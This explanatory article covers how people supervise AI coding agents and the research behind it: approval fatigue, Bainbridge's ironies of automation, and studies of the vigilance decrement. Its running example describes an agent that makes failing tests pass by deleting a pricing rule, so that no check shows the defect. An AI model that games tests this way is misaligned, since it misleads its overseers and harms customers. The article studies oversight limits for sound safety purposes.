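# Human attention and skill when supervising AI agents: the ironies of automation and the vigilance decrement

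## What does supervising an AI agent involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, without a person directing each step. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent takes an instruction, plans a series of actions, performs them, reads the results and continues until it finishes or gets stuck.

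Published definitions of an AI agent vary a little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses using tools and interacting with an outside environment. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the task has several steps with uncertain outcomes. Both definitions specify that the agent works "with little to no human oversight". So, almost by definition, nobody watches an agent closely, yet companies and lawmakers expect somebody to catch its mistakes. The supervisor is the person expected to notice when an agent or other automated system goes wrong and to step in.

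People usually call this arrangement "human in the loop". Bengio and colleagues use the phrase only for people who review and approve actions before a system executes them, but it commonly refers to anyone who must approve, watch or review what an automated system does.

Agents need supervision partly because their users leave so many decisions to them. A user states a goal, and the agent turns it into a plan and then into actions. Things can go wrong at either step, a problem that Passi and Singh (2026) call the "goal-plan-execution gap" in *The Oversight Fallacy*. In their account, the user hands over discretion as well as labour: the agent decides how to do the job, and the user may never learn that there was a choice.

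### One task, from instruction to finished change

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives the example of the instruction "fix the failing tests". A test is a short program that checks whether other code gives the right answer. The agent might run all the tests, read the error messages, find the files involved, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

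Suppose the code belongs to an online shop. One test checks that a £100 order with a 10% coupon costs £90, but the code returns £100. The shop does not allow coupons on sale items. Somebody recently broke the line that looks up whether an item is on sale, so the code treats everything as a sale item and the coupon never works. The agent goes through its six steps, edits one file, and every test passes.

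That result could have come from the right edit, which repairs the broken lookup, or from a wrong one, which deletes the rule about sale goods. If no test includes a sale item, the tests pass either way, and after the wrong edit the shop gives customers a coupon discount on top of the sale price. This is a silent defect, meaning an error in finished work that no failed test or warning reveals.

The change then has to get into the shop's real code. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, a person can assign a task to the Copilot agent. The agent works on the task and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared code. The person reads the proposal, then asks for corrections, makes them by hand, or merges the change.

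A supervisor could catch the bad edit when the agent asks permission to make it, while the agent is working, or in the pull request. Supervisors can also act earlier, by setting limits on the agent and agreeing on a plan with it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) counts this preparation as oversight too.

### Approving each action

A permission prompt is a request for approval that the agent shows the user before it takes an action. It shows one item, usually a command or a proposed edit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the user's judgement into two parts: what the operation will do, and whether it fits the task the user delegated. In the shop, the prompt would show one line being deleted from a pricing file. That fits a task about prices well enough, but the consequences are harder to judge because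 the prompt doesn't explain why someone wrote the line.

When an agent asks for approval, it waits for an answer, so in principle the person can take as long as they need. But the work has stopped, the person wants it to continue, and another prompt is probably coming. Over many prompts, people may develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading closely.

The number of prompts depends on the product and its settings. In Claude Code's Manual mode, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The shop task would therefore bring up about three prompts, two for running the tests and one for the edit. A user who approves the test command in advance would see only the prompt for the edit. Under the standard preset described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's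 coding agent, Codex, edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but asks before it edits files outside that folder or uses the network. The same task could therefore finish without any prompts.

Users can also approve less often and earlier. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent researches the task and proposes a plan, then waits for the user to accept it before changing any code. But a user who read "correct the coupon logic" in a plan would have no warning about the sale rule.

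In recent versions of Claude Code, a terminal session normally starts in a mode where a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user, whose approval used to be the default.

### Watching the agent work

A person who opens a running Copilot session can see the agent's reasoning, the files it reads and the changes it makes in real time. The watcher has to notice when the work goes wrong. The sign might be a wrong assumption about what the user wanted, a file unrelated to the task, or the same failed attempt for the fourth time. In the shop example, it might be one sentence stating that the sale rule blocks the coupon and can be removed.

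The watcher has very little time to act on it, because the agent does not wait and may make the edit within seconds of that sentence. In Claude Code, the watcher can press Escape, which stops the agent at once, or type a correction, which reaches the agent only after the commands already running have finished.

Passi and Singh treat approval points as part of real-time monitoring, but answering an approval prompt and watching a scrolling log make different demands on a person. A prompt halts the agent and marks when a decision is needed, while a log does neither. With a good agent, nearly everything in the log is fine, so the watcher spends the session waiting for a problem that seldom occurs.

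### Reviewing the result

A reviewer sees what the agent has made. For code, this is usually a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. OpenAI advises users to treat Codex's changes like any other pull request, which means running checks and reading the diffs. Reviewing can also mean trying out the result. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent adds a "like" button, runs the tests and returns the work, and the user then checks the button by hand.

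The reviewer has to notice both errors and omissions, such as a missing rule about sale goods or a missing test for them. Some errors are hard to detect. Passi and Singh describe one that can arise in a laboratory that films fruit flies and labels their leg movements frame by frame. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. If an agent passes data between them without allowing for this, every label shifts by one frame, but the code still runs without an error and the graph looks plausible.

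Reviewing allows the most time, since a pull request can wait for days. It also requires the most reading, at least for someone who wants to know how the agent reached its result as well as what the result is. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long.

For some actions, even a long review comes too late. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can undo the edit. Anthropic warns that this does not work for actions on remote systems such as databases. If the agent has already put the new pricing code into the live shop, the change has affected customers before the reviewer reads about it.

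### Noticing, understanding and correcting

If the reviewer does notice something odd about the deleted line, she must then find out what the line did and why the test failed in the first place, in code she did not write. Understanding such code can be slow even when nothing is wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who wanted to make a very small change to agent-written code, something like a font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the code fitted together.

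Correcting the fault is a separate task. The reviewer has to restore the rule, find the broken lookup and repair it, or get the agent to do so. If the agent is still running, correcting it may not work. Another developer in the same interviews found that redirecting the agent did not get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start over. Each new attempt needs another review because the agent may also have changed other parts of the code.

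A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A newcomer may spot the deleted line without knowing whether it matters, while an expert who would understand it at a glance may scroll past it. Someone else may diagnose the fault correctly but lack the permission or practice to repair it. Passi and Singh make the related point that an agent's stop button is useful only to a person who can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. The distinction also matters when interpreting research, because an experiment that counts how many rare signals people detect measures noticing and doesn't test whether the same people could have fixed the problem.

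### When the user is the supervisor

A control room operator in a power station is employed and trained to supervise, and does so for a limited shift. The supervisor of an AI agent is often just its user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe this as a dual role in which the same person pursues a goal with the agent's help and is supposed to check that the agent pursues it safely. These roles conflict because time spent checking reduces the time the agent was meant to save.

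Users are well placed to judge whether an agent's action fits the task, because they know best what they wanted. But answering a permission prompt also requires understanding what the action will do, and agents let people take on work that they could not do or check themselves. For example, a user may know how a shop's checkout should work without knowing what a command will do to the shop's database.

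### Four terms from research on automation

Researchers were studying people who supervise machines long before there were AI agents, and their vocabulary carries over.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually after it has worked well. For example, a cook whose oven timer has never failed stops checking the food while it bakes.

Automation bias means following an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a driver might follow the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. Bengio and colleagues define automation bias broadly enough to include complacency, which often occurs alongside it.

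Situation awareness is knowing what state a system is in, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. A driver with good situation awareness knows that there is a lorry in the next lane, that this rules out a sudden swerve, and that the lorry will probably move over at the junction ahead.

Deskilling is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. Someone who has followed a navigation system for years may no longer be able to find their way across town without it, and someone who has used one since they started driving may never have learned how.

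### Three claims

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a task leaves people to monitor it and take over when needed, but also makes them worse at both. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents, arguing that long use of them erodes the abilities needed to oversee them. Such arguments tend to conflate three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

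**Attention fades quickly.** Psychologists use the word vigilance for sustained attention to a source in which a person must notice rare events. The claim is that vigilance drops soon after a watch begins, over minutes and hours. This applies most directly to a person following an agent's log. Someone who reads a diff for ten minutes isn't keeping watch in the same sense. Someone who answers prompts falls in between, because prompts may come often while harmful ones are rare.

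**Monitoring erodes skill** over months or years. A programmer who reviews an agent's code every day and writes none would gradually lose the ability to write it, and perhaps the ability to judge it. A beginner in the same position might never develop either ability. To test this claim, researchers have to measure what people can do without the machine and compare that with their own earlier performance or with the performance of people who kept doing the work.

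**Supervisors get the harder cases and are less prepared for them.** A machine that handles the routine work leaves its supervisor with the cases it could not handle, and the supervisor comes to them with little recent practice and a poor grasp of the current situation. This could be true even of someone alert and highly skilled, who would still lack context after an agent had worked alone for an hour. The claim is both that the leftover cases are harder and that the people who receive them are less ready than if they had been doing the work all along. Agents add a complication, because a hard case may never reach a person. In the shop, the agent dealt with the hard part by deleting a rule, and the reviewer received a short diff and a full set of passing tests.

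## What did Bainbridge argue in 1983, and how much of it applies to AI agents?

Bainbridge (1983) made all three of these claims in a five-page paper, *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemicals and steel, where operators keep temperatures, pressures and levels within limits, and she took some examples from aircraft cockpits. Automatic controllers were taking over much of this work. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what you might expect. The paper's central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be.

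### The leftover tasks

Bainbridge argued that designers who try to eliminate operators, because they think them unreliable and inefficient, face two problems. Designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. Designers also can take away only the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody chose to suit a person. Often nobody has thought much about how to support operators in doing them.

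In a mostly automated plant, the operator has to monitor whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it isn't, call a more experienced colleague or take over. Bainbridge discussed taking over first because a person who could not take over would also have trouble monitoring.

### What taking over requires

Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the feel for how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator raising a tank from 60 to 70 degrees makes a few adjustments, and the temperature climbs smoothly. A novice turns the heat up too far, then down too far, and the temperature swings around the target. A once experienced operator who has been monitoring an automated process may perform like a novice when he takes over. He will also find it hard to tell whether a swinging temperature means that the plant is faulty or that he has misjudged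 the valve.

When the operator takes over, something has probably gone wrong already, so controlling the plant requires unusual actions. The operator should therefore be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has left him less skilled, and correcting his own mistakes keeps him busy.

Finding the fault also takes knowledge of how the plant behaves. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and that they build this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Operators taught it in a classroom without practical exercises probably won't understand or remember much. In 1983 this problem was still partly hidden, because many people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators would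 lack them.

Finally, the operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge called this knowledge working storage, and it is close to what later researchers call situation awareness. It consists more of conclusions than of readings. For example, the operator may have worked out that a tank will be full in ten minutes, so a valve can wait. This knowledge takes time to build. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act quickly when an automatic system fails doesn't have that time, and decides on very little information.

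### Why she called monitoring an impossible task

If an operator only has to watch and call for help, the colleague who answers still needs recent practice. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, Bainbridge also wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators do not closely check equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. The classic way to force operators to pay attention was to make them log readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

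Bainbridge considered another problem more serious, and it would remain even if the operator's attention never faded. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it does the job well. If decisions can be fully specified, a computer can make them faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at a more general level whether its decisions seem acceptable.

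If the company chose a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for these decisions, the operator has no good reason to prefer his own answer when he and the computer disagree. But if he always defers to the computer, he isn't checking anything. This is why Bainbridge called the human monitor's task impossible.

### Why the best systems may need the most training

Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, which she called "perhaps the final irony". Operators get practice at thinking about the process when they deal with frequent alarms. If a plant almost never fails, they get no such practice on the job, so the company has to pay for them to practise elsewhere.

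The training is also hard to design, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and written procedures cannot cover every possibility. Operators therefore need to learn general strategies for solving problems. Bainbridge also found it ironic that companies taught operators to follow instructions but kept them on because the plant needed somebody who could think.

### How much of this rests on studies?

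Bainbridge cited less evidence than her paper's reputation might suggest. She cited studies for the difference between experienced and inexperienced operators, and Mackworth for the limit on how long people can watch effectively. She also cited a 1980 symposium talk about an experiment in which a system performed worse when a computer helped, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

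The studies Bainbridge cited don't fully support her claim that operators lose skill. They compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, and she cited no experiment that tested the same operators before and after a long period of monitoring. In discussing memory, she asked readers to think of a subject they had once passed a school exam in and hadn't thought about since. That is a fair appeal to experience, but it doesn't show how fast a control room operator forgets. In discussing operators' attitudes, she described one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

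The impossible task and the final irony are arguments, so they are only as strong as their premises. One premise of the final irony is that someone will still have to step in when a very reliable system fails. If the system could safely shut itself down instead, its operators would need less training.

Some of the evidence in the paper also favours automation. In one pair of experiments, people controlled a single process better by hand, but they performed better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do. In another study, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots to think. Automating part of a job can therefore leave a person better prepared for trouble, depending on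 which part is automated and how much else the person has to do.

### How the argument has held up

Researchers have mostly tested Bainbridge's argument as a whole by looking for its ironies in later systems. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, reviewed case studies from three fields that depend on technology. They concluded that machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. They also found a new irony in cloud computing, where cheap computing power can make systems less dependable if developers use it to bypass company procedures. Because they relied on published or reported cases, they could not tell how common the problems were.

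In a 2017 retrospective also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch matched Bainbridge's points to accidents, some of which he had helped investigate at the US National Transportation Safety Board. One closely resembles her description of a rusty operator taking over. The captain and staff captain of a cruise ship gave the automatic navigation system the wrong sea state, and the ship began to wander. They raised the limit on how sharply the system could steer, to silence the alarms, and then handed the watch to the second mate. He saw turns he could not explain, switched the system off and steered by hand, which is the usual advice. His corrections made the swings larger, and the ship heeled over by 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

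In another case, an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms sounded almost at once in a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The controllers thought the cause was a harmless gap in the flow, which can form where a pipeline crosses hills. They twice pumped in more oil to close it. They called in supervisors, who agreed with them. The control centre learned that the pipe had burst more than 17 hours later, when someone at the site contacted it.

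Cases like these show that the failures Bainbridge described do happen, but not how often, because investigators seldom write reports about takeovers that went well. Strauch pointed out that accidents had become rarer in aviation, chemical refining and nuclear power. In 1983, two or three major air accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When he wrote, the country's most recent fatal crash of a commercial jet had been in 2013. He thought the likely reasons included better hardware, software, procedures, oversight and training.

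So a system can become much safer while its ironies persist. Strauch expected them to last until someone can build a system free of anomalies, because until then the public and regulators will want a person on hand. He was also pessimistic about the training that Bainbridge thought the best systems would need, because training costs money and brings in none, so companies have little reason to provide more than the rules require. He cited a 2013 report by the US aviation regulator, which found that pilots in many cases taught themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights.

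People who automate a task often assume that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else. Bainbridge did not address this assumption explicitly, but Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, call it the substitution principle and argue that it fails whenever the parts of a system affect one another. They also object to treating human variability as a defect, because people keep systems running by adapting when the work differs from what the designer imagined. Both points matter for AI agents, because an agent changes the user's job as well as taking over part of it, and the user may be the only one who knows about a requirement that nobody wrote down.

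### Which premises carry over to AI agents?

The supervisor of an AI agent nominally has the same job as Bainbridge's plant operator, but whether the two fail for the same reasons depends on her premises, some of which describe plants better than software. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* argues that her findings apply because she wrote about automation that still needs a person to check results and step in. That is the normal arrangement for systems built on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents. The post is right about the arrangement, but it concludes too quickly that her findings hold.

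The premise about manual skill has almost no counterpart in supervising AI agents. Nobody steers a coding agent by feel, and editing a line in a pricing file a second too late doesn't make its value oscillate. A supervisor who is out of practice at typing code loses some speed and little else.

**Knowledge of the task** matters at least as much as it did in a plant. A reviewer has to know what the shop's rule about sale goods was for to see that deleting it was a mistake, and programmers learn such things largely by writing code and finding out why it breaks. The remark about borrowed skills also applies. Many people who supervise coding agents today learned to program before agents existed, so their performance may be a poor guide to that of people who start out with agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current ways of developing and deploying agents contribute to the loss of the abilities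 that oversight requires, but theirs is a position paper, and the claim needs to be tested with measurements.

Bainbridge's operators had once known their plant, or had worked beside people who had. Someone who has never built a database and asks an agent to build one has no skill to lose. But Bainbridge also argued that people acquire knowledge only through practice with feedback, and this person doesn't get that practice because the agent does the work.

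**Knowledge of the current state** also goes out of date when an AI agent works alone, but the user has more time to update it. After an hour, the user's knowledge of the project is an hour old, like that of an operator called to a plant that has been running automatically. Unlike a chemical reaction, which continues while the operator catches up, the project's files stop changing once the agent stops, so the user can take their time reading the log and the changes to work out the current state.

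Users might prefer to read the agent's summary, but it is unclear how much they would learn from it. Bainbridge raised the same question, speculatively, about displays. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better the more they have to think about its meaning, so she wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they could take it in without thinking.

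**Sustained watching.** The half-hour limit could apply to somebody following an agent's log, but hardly to a reviewer reading a finished change.

**Time pressure** is the biggest difference between supervising agents and supervising industrial plants, and the difference mostly favours the agent's supervisor. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective when they have to hurry. She knew that some processes, such as flying an aircraft, cannot simply be stopped, but many agent tasks can. For example, a pull request can wait for review, and an agent that has asked for permission waits for an answer.

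Other software doesn't allow such a pause. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, applied Bainbridge's argument to automated share trading. People take about 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a simple sound or light, while the fastest trades at the time took about 10 microseconds, so a system could make tens of thousands of trades before anyone reacted. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital started using a new program and lost $440 million in the 45 minutes it took to stop it. An agent with access to a live shop or a payment system is more like this case than the pull request.

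Time also does little to help people who don't know that anything is wrong. The pipeline controllers had 17 hours, but a wrong explanation seemed to account for the alarms.

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank has a slow leak, the controller keeps the level steady by gradually opening the inlet, until it can open no further. Strauch described how this kind of compensation nearly killed everyone aboard a Boeing 747 flying to San Francisco. One of the four engines lost power, and the autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The force of the dive pulled the landing gear out, which slowed the aircraft enough for the pilots to regain control and land in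 San Francisco.

AI agents can fail in a way that is harder to notice than either of these. The faults in the leaking tank and the 747 became impossible to miss once they reached a physical limit. In the shop, the agent removed the rule that kept a test from passing, so everything the reviewer could see suggested success. No physical limit exposes this defect, so it lasts until a customer or an accountant notices that sale goods are selling for too little.

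Failures in ordinary software can also go unnoticed. According to the reconstruction of the Knight Capital loss that Baxter and Cartlidge found most convincing, the firm accidentally released its test software along with the new program. The test software repeatedly bought at the higher price and sold at the lower one. It was not designed to report profit or loss, so the traders did not know anything was wrong. Cartlidge had seen a similar problem on a smaller scale in laboratory experiments with trading robots. A bug made the robots trade at prices far from sensible ones, and although the market was very simple, the researchers found the bug only when they analysed the data afterwards.

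**The impossible task** of checking the machine's decisions becomes partly possible with AI agents. Bainbridge's argument assumed that those decisions could be fully specified, but people tend to give agents work that nobody has fully specified. For example, a shop owner might ask an agent to "fix the failing tests", an instruction that leaves out her rule that customers must not use coupons on sale goods. She can rightly overrule the agent on that rule, even if it is a much better programmer than she is.

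Checking an agent's work can also be much easier than doing it. Bainbridge's operator could not check the computer because he would have had to repeat its calculations at its speed. With many agent tasks, a person can test the result without following the agent's reasoning, provided she thinks of the right test. The owner, for example, can put a sale item in the basket, enter a coupon and look at the price.

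Salerno and colleagues separated judging whether an operation fits the task from judging what it will do. The user's advantage is almost entirely in the first judgment. The second is technical, and a user who asked an agent to write a database command because she couldn't write it herself is in much the same position as Bainbridge's monitor when she has to approve it. As agents improve, more users will be in that position for more of their work.

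**Training** looks like a bigger problem for AI agents than it was for industrial plants. A user stays in practice at finding mistakes if her agent makes a visible one every afternoon, but not if it makes one a month, which is Bainbridge's final irony again. Airlines can send their pilots to a simulator, but an agent's user may have had no training in supervising it and may have no employer responsible for providing any. Much of what researchers know about people and automation comes from highly trained operators, and Strauch, discussing self-driving cars, similarly warned that automation was spreading to people with far less skill.

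### One supervisor and many agents

Groups of AI agents write to one another, unlike the controllers in even a large plant of the kind Bainbridge discussed, and somebody may have to read what they wrote. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days.

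Reading 70,000 items at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, or nearly five 40-hour weeks. Ten seconds would be enough for a short message but far too little for a long file. A supervisor reading at that pace for eight hours a day would get through about 2,900 items, while the agents produced roughly 14,000 a day. This case is extreme and doesn't apply to a person working with one coding agent. But here the supervisor loses the advantage that pausing gave her, because she would still have nearly five weeks of reading to do after stopping all 1,200 agents.

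Three investigators worked on the case. Besides the messages, they had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work, more than they could read. METR reported that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as "often-unreliable". Bainbridge had asked who would notice when the alarm system was not working properly, and the same question applied to the agents that read for the investigators.

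## How quickly does attention fail when almost nothing goes wrong?

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching goes back to a military problem. During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared as small blips on a screen. The longer the operators had been watching, the more blips they missed, although they were well trained and had good reason to care. According to the US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

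### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth reduced the operators' job to a laboratory test. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the participant had to report the jump. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. On these figures, only one step in 100 to 150 was a signal, the researchers' word for an event the watcher has to report.

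Participants watched for either one or two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Researchers use the term "vigilance decrement" for this decline in detecting rare events during a watch.

Watchers miss more signals as time passes, but they don't stop noticing them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces a 1963 chart of results from three laboratories whose tasks had about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from nearly 85% to about 75%. In another, it fell from roughly 67% to slightly above 50% after two hours, and in the third, from roughly 72% to slightly above 50% after 80 minutes. Even at the start, watchers missed between about one in seven and one in three signals.

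Mackworth also found that a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored people's performance completely. Other participants watched for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but when a message after an hour urged them to try harder, they suddenly detected many more signals.

The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement did. In another version of the experiment, a second display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned participants to be on high alert and expect more signals then, but the warning had no effect.

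### How soon does the decline begin?

Comparing half-hour periods can show that people did worse in the second than in the first, but not when they started to get worse. Later experiments found that the decline began much earlier. The National Research Council's chapter cites a 1974 analysis by Teichner, which found that the decline was usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch and that at least half of it happened in the first 15 minutes.

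Performance can decline even sooner on harder tasks. In 1983 Nuechterlein and colleagues showed people a series of blurred digits and asked them to respond to zeros. Performance fell within the first few minutes. In a 1963 experiment by Jerison, people monitored three displays at once, and the decline was visible from the first signal.

Bainbridge's half-hour therefore overestimates how long attention lasts on some tasks and underestimates it on others. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch, any of which could produce a signal at any moment. People's detection declined very little or not at all over several hours, though they missed plenty of signals throughout. Performance also held steady in Fisk and Schneider (1981), where people had practised a detection task over several hundred trials until they could do it with almost no effort.

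People on watch miss more signals when the signals are faint or brief, and when they cannot predict when or where the next one will appear. They also miss more when ordinary events come more often. A watcher looking for slightly brighter flashes detects fewer of them at 30 flashes a minute than at five, and her performance usually falls more steeply, even if the proportion of bright flashes is the same.

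Part of the reason may be that a slow, regular stream lets people rest between events. At five flashes a minute, a watcher can look away for most of each 12-second gap without missing anything. When experimenters made the timing irregular, so that people had to keep watching, performance got worse.

### Do people see less, or report less?

Someone who fails to report a double jump may not have seen it, or may have half seen it and decided not to press the button. The detection rate is the same in both cases. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) criticises the classic research for relying on that rate.

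Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms, which are reports of signals that weren't there. The theory assumes that every event gives the watcher some evidence that it is a signal. Signals give more evidence on average, but the amount varies, so a weak signal can look like an ordinary event. The watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

How well a person can tell signals from ordinary events is called sensitivity, written d'. How much evidence she wants before reporting is the response criterion, written c. If H is the hit rate (the share of signals she reports) and F is the false-alarm rate (the share of ordinary events she reports by mistake), then:

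d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d' means better discrimination. A c of zero means the person favours neither answer, and a higher c means she is more reluctant to report.

Suppose a watcher reports 85% of signals early in her shift and 70% late in it, while her false alarm rate falls from 5% to 2%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common.

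| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 0.85 | 0.05 | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Late in the watch | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2.58 | 0.76 |

Her sensitivity has hardly changed, but she has become much more reluctant to report a signal. The change in her criterion alone would have lowered her hit rate from 85% to about 72%, while the change in her sensitivity alone would have lowered it only to about 84%. So most of the extra misses late in the watch are signals she would have reported earlier on the same evidence.

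Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether people report fewer signals as a watch goes on because they become more cautious or because their sensitivity, measured as d', falls. Broadbent and Gregory found that year that people became more cautious while d' stayed the same. Also that year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d' fell when people watched a clock whose hand moved continuously and occasionally paused. In 1968 Jane Mackworth compared that clock with the one Norman Mackworth had used, whose hand moved in jumps, and d' fell only with the continuous one. In 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reported that a stricter criterion for reporting a signal nearly always explained at least part of the decline and frequently explained all of it. Where sensitivity fell by a statistically significant amount, it fell by about 20%.

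Parasuraman proposed in the late 1970s that sensitivity (d') falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, some people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each burst contained all the information they needed to judge it. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Over 45 minutes, sensitivity fell only for people who did the memory task at the faster rate of 30 sounds a minute.

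See and colleagues (1995) combined 42 studies from 1980 to 1992 and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of the studies' 138 experimental conditions. The average effect size was 0.73, which is the drop in sensitivity from the first period to the last, divided by a measure of how much the scores varied. It therefore shows how far sensitivity fell, but not how quickly.

The speed of events mattered much more in some tasks than in others. When people compared a physical quality such as loudness with a remembered standard, the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. When they judged letters, digits or other symbols with all the information in front of them, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. Faster events slightly reduced the predicted effect when people judged a physical quality with all the information in front of them, or compared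 symbols with a remembered standard.

### Why the measurements are in dispute

The formulas can make sensitivity appear to have fallen when it has not. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people make hardly any false alarms. When a watcher on such a task becomes more cautious, her hits fall, but her false alarms are already too close to zero to fall much further. If H drops from 85% to 70% while F stays the same, the first formula gives a fall of 0.51 in d'. This is about five times the fall in the example above, although the watcher may only have become more cautious.

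Lapses of attention cause a similar problem. Suppose the same watcher spends a fifth of the later period daydreaming and reports nothing during that time, but otherwise performs exactly as she did at the start. Her hit rate falls from 85% to 68% and her false-alarm rate from 5% to 4%. The formulas give a d' of 2.22 and a c of 0.64, as if she had become both less sensitive and more cautious.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that problems like the first one had misled researchers who used short, easy modern tasks. They asked people to respond when a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the second group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which caused more false alarms. In an analysis of only the animal words, this group still became more cautious over time, but its sensitivity did not fall.

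Fraulini and colleagues defended the older view in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings* (2017). Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature, and think it is unwarranted to rule out sensitivity losses in every kind of vigilance task.

A newer method varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people report it at each strength, which gives a curve that rises as the signal gets stronger. If people become more cautious, the curve shifts sideways, because they need a stronger signal before they report it. If they become less sensitive, the curve gets flatter. If their minds wander, they miss even some of the strongest signals, so the curve never reaches 100%.

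The first results from this method were mixed. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) found evidence of all three changes in 99 young adults. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2023) applied the method to 553 people who had done a different task, and its results pointed to caution and lapses of attention.

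McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, then used a task that should have reduced sensitivity if any task would. Their 356 participants judged whether two small marks, shown in moving visual noise 40 times a minute, were further apart than a set distance. Over time, participants became more cautious, had more lapses and guessed less often that there was a signal, but there was decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had seemed to show such a loss, and concluded that it was an artefact of the statistical model.

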